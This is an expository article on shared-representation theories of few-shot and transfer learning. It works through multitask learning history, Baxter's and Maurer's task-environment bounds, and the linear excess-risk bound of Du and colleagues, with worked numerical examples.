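# Shared low-dimensional representations as a theory of few-shot and transfer learning

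## Learning a new task with features learned from other tasks

Transfer learning uses data from some prediction tasks to improve performance on a different one. In few-shot learning, the new task has only a handful of labelled examples, sometimes one per category. A common way to do both at once starts with a representation, a function that turns a raw input, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers called features. Engineers learn the representation from tasks with plenty of data, then fit a simple predictor on the features for the new task. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) describes the best-known example, in which engineers take a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keep its earlier layers, and retrain only the final ones on the new data.

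One family of theories explains why this approach works by assuming that all the tasks depend on the input through the same small set of features. If so, a model can learn the features from the tasks with plenty of data, and it needs the few examples of the new task only to learn how to combine them.

### A current example

Meta's image encoder DINOv3 (*DINOv3*, 2025) learned its features from unlabelled images. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) froze a version of it and fitted a linear classifier on its output for eleven standard datasets, which include pet breeds, car models, textures and satellite images. The classifier averaged 62.0% accuracy with one labelled image per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with sixteen. The version they used reduces each 224 × 224 image from 150,528 numbers (three colour values per pixel) to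 768.

Few-shot accuracy seems to depend mostly on the features. When Bensaid and colleagues held the features fixed and compared ways of fitting the final predictor, the elaborate methods did not materially improve on a well-regularised linear one. Changing the encoder made a much larger difference. Their own linear method, which treats each class name as an extra training example, averaged 71.1% accuracy with one image per class on features from CLIP, an older model trained on captioned images, and 87.1% on features from the newer and larger PE-Core-L.

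The same features can still serve one new task well and another badly. In *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026), linear classifiers trained on DINOv3 features with four images per class reach 99.5% accuracy on flowers, 77.3% on birds and 53.1% on traffic signs. Some of that spread arises because some datasets are harder. Comparing DINOv3 with a second encoder, the caption-trained DFN, on the same datasets controls for this difference in difficulty. The two encoders have nearly equal averages over twelve datasets (76.7% and 75.9%), but DFN is 10 points worse on birds and 15 points better on traffic signs, so which encoder has the more useful features depends on the task.

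DINOv3 fits the theory only loosely because its training used no labelled source tasks. The ImageNet case fits better because recognising each category of photograph counts as a separate task.

### Early work on shared features

Caruana (1994), in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, traced the idea of sharing features between tasks to two earlier sources. One was Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that networks should generalise better if they learn to represent the underlying regularities of a domain. The other was Yaser Abu-Mostafa's "hints", a way of feeding facts about the domain into a network through its outputs.

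Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, gave the standard account. The network has one hidden layer, which all tasks share, and a separate output for each task. In one experiment the main task was to steer a simulated car from a strip of 32 pixels, and eight extra outputs were trained to predict such things as the position of the road's centre and edges. The network with all nine outputs had 16% less steering error than the best single-task network, though both were trained on the same images and differed only in their labels. As a control, Caruana shuffled the extra labels at random among the images, and the advantage disappeared. The gain therefore came from information in the extra labels and not from a side effect of having more outputs, such as added noise during training.

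Caruana's simplest explanation is statistical. If two tasks depend on the same feature and their labels have independent noise, a network that learns the feature for both tasks can average over the two sources of noise, as if it had more data. If a task doesn't need a feature, the network can keep that task's weight on it small.

Other researchers studied tasks that arrive one after another. The earliest such work, by Lorien Pratt and others, made training faster but did not improve accuracy. In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1995), Thrun ran what would now count as a few-shot experiment, in which a learner had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. The learner also had 100 pictures of each of five other objects (a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a coke can and a book). A method that averages the labels of known examples, weighted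 by their closeness to the new image, classified 60.4% of test images correctly using raw pixels and 74.4% using a representation learned from the other five objects. Guessing would give 50%.

In the same experiment, a network with a shared hidden layer, Caruana's design, reached only 62.1% from one picture each, so sharing alone did not guarantee good results. With 20 training examples, an ordinary network without transfer reached 88.4%, compared with 81.7% for the learned representation. Features from other tasks help most when target data are scarce. Thrun and Pratt (1998) introduced a book of such work, *Learning to Learn*. In its chapter *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, Thrun (1998) again found that transfer methods beat comparable single-task methods when data were scarce.

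Theory lagged behind. Jonathan Baxter had begun to prove bounds for learners that share a representation, but Caruana complained that the theories of the time didn't adequately define what makes tasks related. Those theories also assumed that the shared layer stays the same size as tasks are added, whereas Caruana usually got the best results by enlarging it. The model below answers the complaint about relatedness by defining tasks as related if they use the same features, but it still assumes that the shared layer has a fixed size.

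### What it costs to fit d coefficients

The baseline for measuring the benefit of a shared representation is learning one task from its own examples alone. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label is y = ⟨θ, x⟩ + noise. Here θ is an unknown list of d coefficients, ⟨θ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of θ and x, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Least squares estimates θ by minimising the total squared error on the n₂ available examples, where n₂ is larger than d.

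The cost of this follows from a short geometric argument:

1. Collect the noise in the n₂ labels into one vector ε with n₂ entries. Its expected squared length is σ² along each of n₂ perpendicular directions.
2. As the d coefficients vary, the vector of n₂ predictions sweeps out a space of only d dimensions. Least squares projects the labels onto that space.
3. The true values ⟨θ, x⟩ already lie in the space, so the projection leaves them alone. The error in the predictions is therefore the projection of ε, which keeps d of its n₂ directions.
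4. The expected total squared error is σ²d, and the average per example is **σ²d/n₂**.

Each coefficient thus adds σ²/n₂ to the error, including coefficients whose true value is zero.

The argument above covers only the inputs in the sample. For new inputs, Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the expected error as σ²d/(n₂ − d − 1) when the inputs are Gaussian. Mourtada also proves that, for any input distribution, no method can guarantee an error below σ²d/(n₂ − d + 1) if θ is unrestricted. Both expressions are close to σ²d/n₂ when n₂ is much larger than d, and both grow sharply as n₂ falls towards d. A better algorithm therefore can't remove the factor d without some prior knowledge about θ.

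If the label is a linear function of k known features of x, the same four steps apply with k in place of d, and the error falls to σ²k/n₂. Suppose d = 1,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1. With 2,000 Gaussian examples, Mourtada's formula gives an error of about 1.0 for regression on the raw inputs and 0.005 for regression on the ten features. With 100 examples, regression on the raw inputs has no unique solution, while regression on the features has an error of 0.11.

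### The model and the two-stage procedure

In practice nobody hands over the features, and the source tasks have to reveal them. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, set this up as follows. There are T source tasks with n₁ examples each, and one target task with n₂ examples, where n₂ is much smaller than n₁. For every task t, the label is

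y = ⟨w_t, φ(x)⟩ + noise.

Here φ is the representation, which maps the d numbers of x to k features, and w_t is the head of task t, a list of k weights. The target task's head is w₀. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of x. The theory depends on the assumption that all tasks, including the target, share the same φ and differ only in their heads, which is why φ has no subscript.

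The learner then works in two stages.

1. **Source stage.** Choose a representation φ̂ and all T source heads together, so as to minimise the average squared error over the n₁T source examples.
2. **Target stage.** Freeze φ̂, throw the source heads away, and fit a new head ŵ₀ by least squares on the n₂ target examples.

Much of the theory concerns the linear case, in which φ(x) = Bᵀx for a matrix B with d rows and k columns. Task t then has the coefficient vector θ_t = Bw_t, so the coefficient vectors of all tasks lie in one k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, called the shared subspace. Separate regressions for T tasks would fit dT coefficients, whereas the source stage fits dk numbers for B and kT for the heads. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and T = 100, that is 11,000 numbers instead of 100,000.

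The source data cannot fully determine φ, because replacing the features with k linearly independent combinations of them and adjusting the heads to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because the target stage fits its head from scratch. In the linear case, only the shared subspace matters, so we can assume the columns of B are orthonormal.

| Symbol | Meaning |
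|---|---|
| T | number of source tasks |
| n₁ | examples per source task |
| n₂ | examples for the target task |
| d | numbers in a raw input |
| k | features in the representation |
| φ, or B in the linear case | the shared representation |
| w_t, w₀ | head of source task t, head of the target task |

Other papers use other letters. Tripuraneni and colleagues study the same two stages with more general heads and loss functions. They write t for T, n for n₁, m for n₂, r for k and h for φ.

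### Excess risk and the two covariances

Excess risk measures success here. It is the expected squared error of the learned predictor on new target data, minus that of the true φ and w₀. Noise in the new labels adds σ² to both errors, so it cancels, leaving the average of (⟨ŵ₀, φ̂(x)⟩ − ⟨w₀, φ(x)⟩)² over target inputs. (Du and colleagues include a factor of ½, which doesn't affect bounds that ignore constants.) If φ̂ were perfect, the excess risk would be about σ²k/n₂. In the linear case, Du and colleagues bound the additional risk from errors in φ̂ by a term of order dk/(n₁T), which shrinks as the total number of source examples grows.

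The harm from a given error in φ̂ depends on two matrices. The first is the input covariance Σ_t of task t, which is the average of xxᵀ over the task's inputs, assuming they have mean zero. It measures how much the inputs vary along each direction. In the linear case the excess risk is exactly (θ̂₀ − θ₀)ᵀΣ₀(θ̂₀ − θ₀), so an error along a given direction adds more to the excess risk when the target inputs vary more along that direction. The second is the task covariance S, a k-by-k matrix that is the average of w_t w_tᵀ over the source tasks. It measures how heavily the source heads use each feature. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_k, is the average squared weight on the combination of features that the source tasks use least.

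So the source and target tasks can share every feature and still weight the features differently, either because their inputs vary differently or because their heads differ. Two small examples illustrate this. In both, φ has two uncorrelated features of an image, shape and colour, and the target task has head (1, 1) on images in which each feature has variance 1.

**The inputs differ.** The source photographs are nearly all grey, so colour has a variance of only 0.01, while shape has a variance of 1. Half of the source tasks have head (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), so they use both features fully and S is the identity matrix. A representation that omits colour raises the error by 1² × 0.01 = 0.01 on each source task, but by 1 on the target task.

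**The heads differ.** The source photographs are now as colourful as the target ones, but the source tasks involve objects that people recognise by shape. Half of these tasks have head (1, 0.1) and half have (1, −0.1), so S has entries 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The target task is to pick out ripe fruit. Leaving out colour again adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 to the error on each source task and 1 to the error on the target.

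In both cases, finding colour reduces the prediction error in the source stage by only 0.01, a gain that noisy labels can easily hide. The remedies are different, though. When the inputs are grey, colourful photographs would help a lot, while new questions about the same grey photographs would help little. When the heads differ, the source stage needs new questions about the existing photographs, and more photographs of the same sort add little per image. The grey inputs are also easier to notice in advance, because anyone can compare Σ_t with Σ₀ using unlabelled images. Finding out that the target task needs a neglected feature takes target labels, which are scarce by assumption.

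The theory has a separate condition for each case. Covariance dominance requires source inputs to vary at least c times as much as target inputs in every direction, for some c > 0. With the grey photographs, c is at most 0.01. Task diversity requires the source tasks together to use every feature that a target task may need, which in the linear case means that λ_k must not be too small. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, so the grey photographs cannot arise in their model. Du and colleagues allow the input covariances to differ for low-dimensional linear representations, but assume a single input distribution for general nonlinear ones.

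## Bounds for tasks drawn at random from one distribution

A shared representation does not by itself make the source data useful, because the source tasks may hardly use a feature that the target needs, as in the ripe-fruit example. An error bound for the target therefore also needs an assumption that relates the target task to the source tasks. The oldest such assumption is that the T source tasks and the target task are all independent draws from one probability distribution over tasks, just as statistics usually assumes for examples.

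Researchers call this distribution over tasks an environment. Each task is itself a probability distribution over inputs and labels, so a learner's data come from drawing T tasks from the environment and then n₁ examples from each task. For example, the tasks in one environment might be telling the letter A from all other characters, telling B from all others, and so on. The assumption that tasks come from an environment is still standard in the theory of meta-learning (learning from many tasks how to learn new ones), and *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) is a recent paper that uses it.

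### Baxter's model

An ordinary learner searches a hypothesis space, the set of predictors it can choose from, for one that fits the data. An expert usually picks this space by hand. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) gave the learner a family of hypothesis spaces and let it pick one using the source tasks. With shared features, each representation φ corresponds to one hypothesis space, made up of the predictors ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ for every possible head w, so picking a hypothesis space means picking φ.

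Baxter scores a representation by its environment error, which is the lowest error any head can reach on a task, averaged over all tasks in the environment. The learner cannot compute this, so it fits the best head to each source task's n₁ examples and averages the T training errors. The model does not assume that some φ fits every task. Baxter proves only that, with enough tasks and examples, a low average training error implies a low environment error.

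For a single φ fixed in advance, and ignoring the error from having finitely many examples, the lowest errors on the T source tasks are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average falls more than ε below the environment error with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). But the learner picks φ after seeing the data, so the average has to be reliable for all candidates at once. With N candidates, the probability of at least one failure is at most N·exp(−2Tε²), so more than log(N/δ)/(2ε²) tasks are enough to keep it below δ.

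A real family of representations has infinitely many members, so N is infinite. Baxter's way around this is to count only the members that differ noticeably. A covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every candidate lies within a chosen distance of one of them, and it takes the place of N. Baxter uses two of them. C* counts the noticeably different ways in which a representation can assign lowest errors to tasks. C_T counts the noticeably different combinations of one representation with T heads. With probability at least 1 − δ, no representation's environment error exceeds its source average by more than ε, provided that

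T ≥ (256/ε²) · log(8C*/δ) and n₁ ≥ (256/(Tε²)) · log(8C_T/δ),

and both numbers are at least 64/ε². (Baxter writes n for T and m for n₁.)

The T in the second denominator helps only if log C_T grows more slowly than T. For a neural network that computes k features using W adjustable weights, Baxter shows that log C* grows in proportion to W and log C_T in proportion to (k + 1)T + W, because each task adds its own head but all tasks share the W weights. Leaving out constants and the dependence on ε, the learner needs about W tasks and k + W/T examples of each. With W = 10,000 and k = 10, k + W/T is 10,010 for one task, 110 for a hundred tasks and 11 for ten thousand. Once the learner has a good φ, it needs only about k examples of a new task.

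For networks built from hard thresholds, Baxter also proves a nearly matching lower bound on the examples per task needed to learn a fixed set of tasks. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, add that for linear classifiers on k linear features, sharing the features doesn't reduce the number of examples needed per task until T exceeds k. This is because any k coefficient vectors lie in some k-dimensional subspace, so requiring them to share one rules nothing out.

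The requirement of about W tasks is harder to believe. Baxter could not prove that so many are necessary and suspected the bound was loose. He and Peter Bartlett trained features with several hundred thousand parameters on only 400 Japanese characters, yet the features were good enough to classify some 2,600 characters the network had never seen.

### The bound of order 1/√T + 1/√n₂

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, kept Baxter's environment and replaced covering numbers with Gaussian averages, which measure how closely a class of functions can match random noise. This removes a logarithmic factor and the explicit dependence on the input dimension. For k linear features and heads of length at most B, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

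excess risk ≤ √(2π) · B · [ k√(tr Σ̂/T) + √(k‖Σ‖/n₂) ] + √(8 ln(4/δ)/T).

Here Σ is the input covariance across the whole environment, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue. The trace tr Σ̂ is the total variance of the source inputs. The loss lies between 0 and 1. The excess risk is averaged over target tasks and measured against the best φ with the best head for each task. If everything except T and n₂ stays fixed, the bound has order 1/√T + 1/√n₂. Maurer and colleagues use the same sample size for source and target tasks, but Du and colleagues point out that Maurer's approach doesn't give a better bound when n₁ is larger than n₂.

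The proof splits the error into two gaps, one for each term:

- **The gap between tasks.** The learner knows how well φ̂ lets a head fit the T source tasks. How well it lets a head fit a new task may be different, because the T tasks are only a sample. This gap has order 1/√T.
- **The gap within the target task.** A head that fits the n₂ target examples may do worse on new inputs from the same task. This gap has order 1/√n₂.

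The second term shows the benefit of sharing. Suppose the inputs have total variance 1, spread evenly over d directions, so ‖Σ‖ = 1/d. The term is then proportional to B√(k/(dn₂)), while the standard bound for learning the task alone is proportional to B/√n₂. Their ratio is √(k/d), which is 0.1 for k = 10 and d = 1,000. If the inputs already vary in only about k directions, the ratio is close to 1, and Maurer and colleagues conclude that sharing isn't worth the extra computation.

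The square roots make these rates look worse than the linear model's rate of σ²k/n₂. They appear because the theorem covers a broad class of losses and does not assume that any representation fits the tasks well.

### Why more examples per task do not shrink the first term

However many examples a source task has, it is still only one draw from the environment. Take a fixed predictor whose true error varies between tasks with variance τ², and whose loss varies between examples of the same task with variance s². Its average error over T tasks with n₁ examples each has variance

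τ²/T + s²/(n₁T).

Raising n₁ removes only the second part, because more examples from the same T tasks make the estimates for those tasks more precise but provide no information about how they differ from the rest of the environment.

The table compares the 1/√T term with what it would be if every source example counted separately.

| Source tasks T | Examples per task n₁ | Total examples | 1/√T | 1/√(n₁T) |
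|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

With 100 tasks, the term is of order 0.1 whether each task has a thousand examples or a million. Spreading 100,000 examples over 10,000 tasks instead of 100 reduces it tenfold. Constants make the actual values larger. With T = 100 and δ = 0.05, the last term in the bound of Maurer and colleagues is 0.59, for a loss that cannot exceed 1, and reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 3,500 tasks.

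A better proof cannot remove this dependence on T, as Maurer and colleagues show with an example. If every task in the environment consists of a single input with a fixed label, more examples of a task only repeat the same pair, so n₁ is irrelevant and T tasks supply only T distinct examples. Choosing φ then becomes ordinary learning from a sample of size T, where an error of order 1/√T is in general unavoidable.

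A small example shows how the error arises. Every label is 1, and the learner must choose between two representations, one computing feature a and the other feature b. In some tasks the input has a = 1 and b = 0, and in the others it has a = 0 and b = 1. A head multiplies the chosen feature by a weight, so it can predict 1 when the feature is 1, but when the feature is 0 it predicts 0 whatever the weight, for a loss of 1. If 55% of tasks have a = 1, choosing a gives an average error of 0.45 and choosing b gives 0.55. Among 100 source tasks, about 55 will have a = 1, give or take 5. In roughly one run in six, b fits the sample better, so the learner chooses it and its average error is 0.1 higher than with a. Extra examples from the same 100 tasks do not change how many of those tasks have a = 1.

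In that case neither representation suits every task. When one does, Du and colleagues note that the unavoidable error falls to order 1/T, which still depends on the number of tasks, T. Suppose that 1% of tasks need colour and the rest need only shape. The chance that 100 source tasks include no colour task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the learner cannot discover that colour matters from any amount of data on those tasks, and it may fail on the 1% of future tasks that need it. *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (2023) shows that faster rates are also possible if the learner picks each task's predictor at random, with exponentially higher probability for predictors that fit better. A condition that normally leads to 1/T rates then always holds across tasks, though the error still depends on T.

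Aliakbarpour and colleagues studied how few examples per task are enough to learn a representation when there are many tasks. Their classifiers separate two classes with a flat boundary in a k-dimensional feature space, and they assume that some representation makes every task perfectly separable. Such a boundary can fit any k + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels, so the learner cannot tell a good representation from a bad one using datasets of that size. With k + 2 points, some labellings become impossible to fit. The learner can then choose the representation that leaves the fewest source datasets impossible to fit, and they prove that this works for any input distribution. However, their bound on the number of tasks grows like (1/ε)ᵏ⁺², apart from logarithmic and other factors. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that factor alone is a trillion. A new task also needs around k/ε² examples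 to fit its own classifier.

Experiments suggest that typical environments are much easier than these worst cases. Maurer and colleagues simulated classification tasks with 50-dimensional inputs and two or five shared features, using at most 150 source tasks. When T was large within that range, the learned features were close to the true ones even with few examples per task, and using them on 50 new tasks worked better than learning each task separately. To show the same advantage from their theorems, they had to plot up to 10¹¹ tasks with 100,000-dimensional inputs, which they attributed partly to loose estimates. Setting k to two when the tasks shared five features hurt accuracy badly, while setting it to five when they shared two hurt only slightly.

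Tripuraneni and colleagues object that most applications of transfer learning have few source tasks and many examples of each. The 1/√T term is then large, and extra examples per task do not reduce it, so the theory does not explain why transfer works in these applications. Du and colleagues remove this limitation by replacing the assumption of randomly drawn tasks with structural conditions on the inputs and the heads.

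### What the assumption provides in return

When tasks are drawn at random from one distribution, the bounds need no separate assumption that the source tasks are diverse. In the colour example, the source tasks are likely to miss colour only if colour tasks are rare, in which case the target is also unlikely to be a colour task. The same reasoning covers inputs, because a task's input distribution is part of the task. If colourful photographs are common in the environment, a large set of source tasks will very probably include some.

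This protection holds only on average over target tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to show that the share of tasks whose lowest error with the learned representation is at least γ is no more than the environment error divided by γ. If the environment error is 0.02, at most 10% of tasks have a lowest error of 0.2 or more. The inequality does not identify those tasks, so picking out ripe fruit could be one of them.

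Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, also draw their source tasks independently from one distribution, but they want a guarantee for every task in the environment, so they again use a coverage condition. They assume that, for any task and any representation, the distribution gives some minimum probability to tasks that are about as easy to learn with that representation as the given task. Enough source tasks will then approximately cover the whole environment. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that the error on a new task falls faster with n₂ as n₁ grows, provided that the number of source tasks grows logarithmically with n₁.

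Engineers usually choose a target task because they need it solved, rather than drawing it at random from the distribution that produced their source tasks. A hospital that adapts ImageNet features to X-rays has no reason to think that its task and the ImageNet categories came from the same distribution. If they did not, the bounds of Baxter and of Maurer and colleagues do not apply to the hospital's task, however many source tasks there are.

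## How the linear error bound is derived

Du and colleagues do not need randomly drawn source tasks. Their conditions on the inputs and the heads let every source example help to find the features, whichever task it belongs to. For linear features φ(x) = Bᵀx, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the source and target examples,

**expected excess risk ≤ C·σ²·[ kd·log(κn₁)/(c·n₁T) + (k + log(1/δ))/n₂ ]**

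where C is a constant that they leave unspecified. The term with n₁T is the cost of learning B, which has d × k entries, from all n₁T source examples. The term with n₂ is the cost of fitting k weights to the target examples. Least squares on the target examples alone would cost about σ²d/n₂.

### The conditions of the theorem

Here c is the constant in the covariance dominance condition, and κ is the largest variance of the source inputs along any direction in any task, divided by the smallest. Because κ must be finite, the inputs of every source task have to vary at least slightly along all d directions. The exact size of κ matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm.

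The table lists the conditions and the steps of the proof that use them. The sign ≫ means "at least a large constant times".

| Condition | Meaning | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed inputs | After rescaling to variance 1 in every direction, the inputs have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance ρ² | steps 1, 2 and 4 |
| Covariance dominance | Σ_t − cΣ₀ has no negative eigenvalue, for every source task t | step 2 |
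| Diverse source heads | λ_k is at least a constant divided by k | step 3 |
| Spread-out target head | w₀ is random, and the average of w₀w₀ᵀ has no eigenvalue above a constant divided by k | step 3 |
| n₁ ≫ ρ⁴(d + log(T/δ)) | Each source task has many more than d examples | steps 1 and 2 |
| n₂ ≫ ρ⁴(k + log(1/δ)) | The target task has many more than k examples | step 4 |
| 2k ≤ d and 2k ≤ T | The representation is small compared with the input and the number of tasks | step 1 |
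| cn₁ ≥ n₂ | The target has fewer examples than each source task, after allowing for c | step 4 |

Du and colleagues assume every head has length about 1, so the k eigenvalues of the task covariance S add up to about 1 and average about 1/k. The diversity condition requires the smallest eigenvalue, λ_k, to be at least a fixed fraction of that average. The proof needs only this condition, which is weaker than a bounded ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix of heads, although Du and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. For example, if one eigenvalue of S is 1/2 and the other k − 1 share the remaining 1/2 equally, the condition holds for every k, but the ratio grows with k.

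The word "expected" in the theorem refers to an average over target heads, drawn from a distribution that doesn't favour any direction much, such as the uniform distribution over vectors of length 1. The theorem assumes that the target task is random, but it doesn't require the source tasks to be random or to come from the same distribution.

### Step 1: the error on the source examples

Let ε be the list of noise values in the n₁T source labels, and let D be the list of differences between the fitted and true predictions on the same examples. The total squared source error is ‖D‖², the squared length of D.

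1. The source stage picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error, and the true coefficients are among the candidates. The fitted model leaves residuals ε − D and the true model leaves residuals ε, so ‖ε − D‖² ≤ ‖ε‖². Expanding the square gives ‖D‖² ≤ 2⟨ε, D⟩. The fitted predictions can therefore be wrong only as far as their errors line up with the noise.
2. The shared representation now limits how well they can line up. The true coefficient vectors of all tasks lie in one k-dimensional subspace and the fitted ones in another, so their differences lie in a subspace V of at most 2k dimensions. Within each task, D is then confined to at most 2k of the n₁ dimensions, and only the noise in those dimensions matters. If N is the squared length of that noise over all tasks, then ⟨ε, D⟩ ≤ √N·‖D‖, and hence ‖D‖² ≤ 4N.
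3. If V were fixed before the labels arrived, N would average at most 2kTσ², which is σ² for each of 2k directions in each of T tasks. This is the same count that gave σ²d for ordinary least squares.
4. In fact V depends on the labels, and it may be a subspace that happens to catch an unusual amount of noise. Baxter met the same difficulty with infinitely many representations, and the remedy here is the same. Du and colleagues take a finite collection of subspaces such that every possible V lies within a distance η of one of them. About (6√(2k)/η)²ᵏᵈ subspaces are enough. Making the bound hold for all of them at once adds σ² times the logarithm of their number, which is roughly σ²kd·log(1/η).
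5. Replacing V by its nearest neighbour in the collection introduces an error of at most about √κ·η·n₁T·σ². Setting η = k/(√κ·n₁) brings this down to kTσ², the same order as the noise in item 3, and turns log(1/η) into log(κn₁).

Leaving out the term for δ, the average squared error per source example, E, satisfies

E ≤ C·σ²·[ kd·log(κn₁)/(n₁T) + k/n₁ ].

Apart from the logarithm, this is again the ordinary least-squares rule, σ² times the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of examples. There are kd coefficients in the representation and kT in the T heads.

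### Step 2: the signal that the learned features miss

A low source error helps on the target task only if it implies that the learned subspace is close to the true one. To measure what the learned subspace misses, suppose we have a task with head w and inputs drawn from the target distribution. Let m(w) be the lowest excess risk that any head on the learned features can reach. It is zero if the learned features can reproduce the true predictions. Because squared error is quadratic, m(w) = wᵀMw for some k-by-k matrix M with no negative eigenvalues. The trace of M is the total variance that the learned features leave unexplained in the k true features.

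In each source task, the fitted predictions are the projection of the labels onto the learned features. Their error has two perpendicular parts: the true signal outside the learned features and the noise inside them. Because the parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the total error from step 1, so the missed signal cannot exceed that total.

This is still a statement about the source examples. Two of the conditions turn it into one about new target inputs:

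- **From the sample to new source inputs.** If the inputs have light tails and n₁ ≫ d, then in every source task the sample variance along every direction is between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true variance. The signal missed on the n₁ examples is then, on average per example, at least 0.9 times the signal missed on new inputs from the same task.
- **From source inputs to target inputs.** By covariance dominance, any given error in the coefficients costs at least c times as much on source inputs as on target inputs. This is true for every possible head, so it is also true for the best one. Task t therefore misses at least c·m(w_t) on its own inputs.

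Together these give an average of m(w_t) over the source tasks of at most E/(0.9c).

### Step 3: from the source heads to the target head

The average of m(w_t) = w_tᵀMw_t over the source tasks equals the trace of MS, which is at least λ_k times the trace of M. Dividing by λ_k gives

trace(M) ≤ E/(0.9·c·λ_k).

The bound divides by λ_k to account for features that the source tasks hardly use. In the ripe-fruit example, λ_k is 0.01, so trace(M) can be 1 even when the average source error is only 0.01.

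When the heads are diverse, 1/λ_k is at most a constant times k, so trace(M) is at most of order kE/c. The average of m(w₀) over random target heads is at most trace(M) times the largest eigenvalue of the average of w₀w₀ᵀ, and that eigenvalue is of order 1/k. The factors of k cancel, so the average missed signal on the target is at most of order E/c.

This step also explains why more examples per task improve this bound but not that of Maurer and colleagues. If λ_k > 0, the source heads span all k dimensions, so every target head is a combination of heads that the source stage already fit. The remaining uncertainty is about B, and every example from every task reduces it.

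The danger of missing a rare feature remains, because the diversity condition only rules it out by assumption. If no source task uses colour, λ_k is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Du and colleagues point out that the condition holds with high probability if the source heads are drawn independently from a Gaussian with similar variance in every direction, but a particular collection of source tasks may not satisfy it.

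### Step 4: fitting the target head

The target stage projects the n₂ target labels onto the k learned features, so its error again consists of the signal the projection misses and the noise it captures. The noise part has an expected squared length of σ²k, or σ²k/n₂ per example. The extra log(1/δ) term makes the bound hold with probability 1 − δ rather than only on average.

To bound the missed signal, the target sample has to reflect the true variance of the inputs only within the space spanned by the learned and true features. That space has at most 2k dimensions, so n₂ ≫ k is enough even when n₂ is far below d. This step relies on the source stage choosing the features without using any target examples. It would fail if the learner also adjusted the features to fit the target labels, as in fine-tuning a whole network.

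Adding the two parts gives the theorem's bound plus an extra term, σ²k/(cn₁), which is the error from estimating the source heads in step 1. Since cn₁ ≥ n₂, this term is at most σ²k/n₂, so the constant C absorbs it.

### A worked example

Suppose d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100, n₁ = 10,000, n₂ = 100 and c = 1. There are then a million source examples. Before constants and logarithms, the two terms of the bound are

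- kd/(c·n₁T) = 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01, so the representation costs 0.01σ²;
- k/n₂ = 10/100 = 0.1, so the target head costs 0.1σ².

The rate for learning from the target alone is d/n₂ = 10, or 10σ².

If the source inputs have equal variance in every direction, κ = 1 and log(κn₁) is the natural logarithm of 10,000, or 9.2. Including this factor raises the source term from 0.01σ² to 0.092σ², nearly as large as the target term, and brings the total to 0.19σ². With κ = 100, the logarithm is 13.8 and the total is 0.24σ². Requiring 95% confidence adds another 0.03σ², because log(1/0.05) is 3. Ten times as many source tasks would reduce the total for κ = 1 from 0.19σ² to 0.11σ², and after that only more target examples would reduce it much further.

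Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when n₂ is below d, so the figure of 10σ² is not the error of any real procedure. Least squares on the target alone would need about 6,200 examples to reach 0.19σ², by Mourtada's formula for Gaussian inputs. A fairer comparison at n₂ = 100 is with a predictor that always outputs zero, which has an excess risk of 1 if the target inputs have variance 1 in every direction and the head has length 1. With σ² = 1, the shared representation has a bound of 0.19 before constants, which is still a large improvement.

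The constants are not small, however. The proof requires every sample variance to be within 10% of the true one. For Gaussian inputs with ten times as many examples as dimensions, the sample variances range from about 0.47 to 1.73 times the true ones. The proof still works with 0.47 and 1.73 in place of 0.9 and 1.1, but C becomes larger. The example is therefore a good guide to how the error changes with k, d, T, n₁ and n₂, but not to its actual value.

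### A target task that nobody drew at random

An average over random heads promises nothing about one particular target task. For a fixed target head, Du and colleagues give the bound

excess risk ≤ C·σ²·[ k²d·log(κn₁)/(c·n₁T) + k²/(c·n₁) + (k + log(1/δ))/n₂ ].

The source term is k times larger because the cancellation in step 3 no longer happens. Suppose k = 10, the source tasks use all ten features equally, and the learned representation omits one feature, which has variance 1. The average source task puts a squared weight of 1/10 on that feature, so omitting it adds 0.1 to the error. The omission also adds 0.1 on average for a random target head, but it adds 1 for a target task that depends only on the missing feature. Step 3 bounds only the total missing variance, so for a fixed head the proof must allow for all of it lying in the one direction the target uses.

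In the worked example with κ = 1, the source term grows to 0.92σ², the middle term adds 0.01σ², and the total is 1.03σ². When σ² = 1, this bound is no better than the error from always predicting zero. Without the assumption on the target head, a million source examples are too few for the theorem to show any benefit at this noise level.

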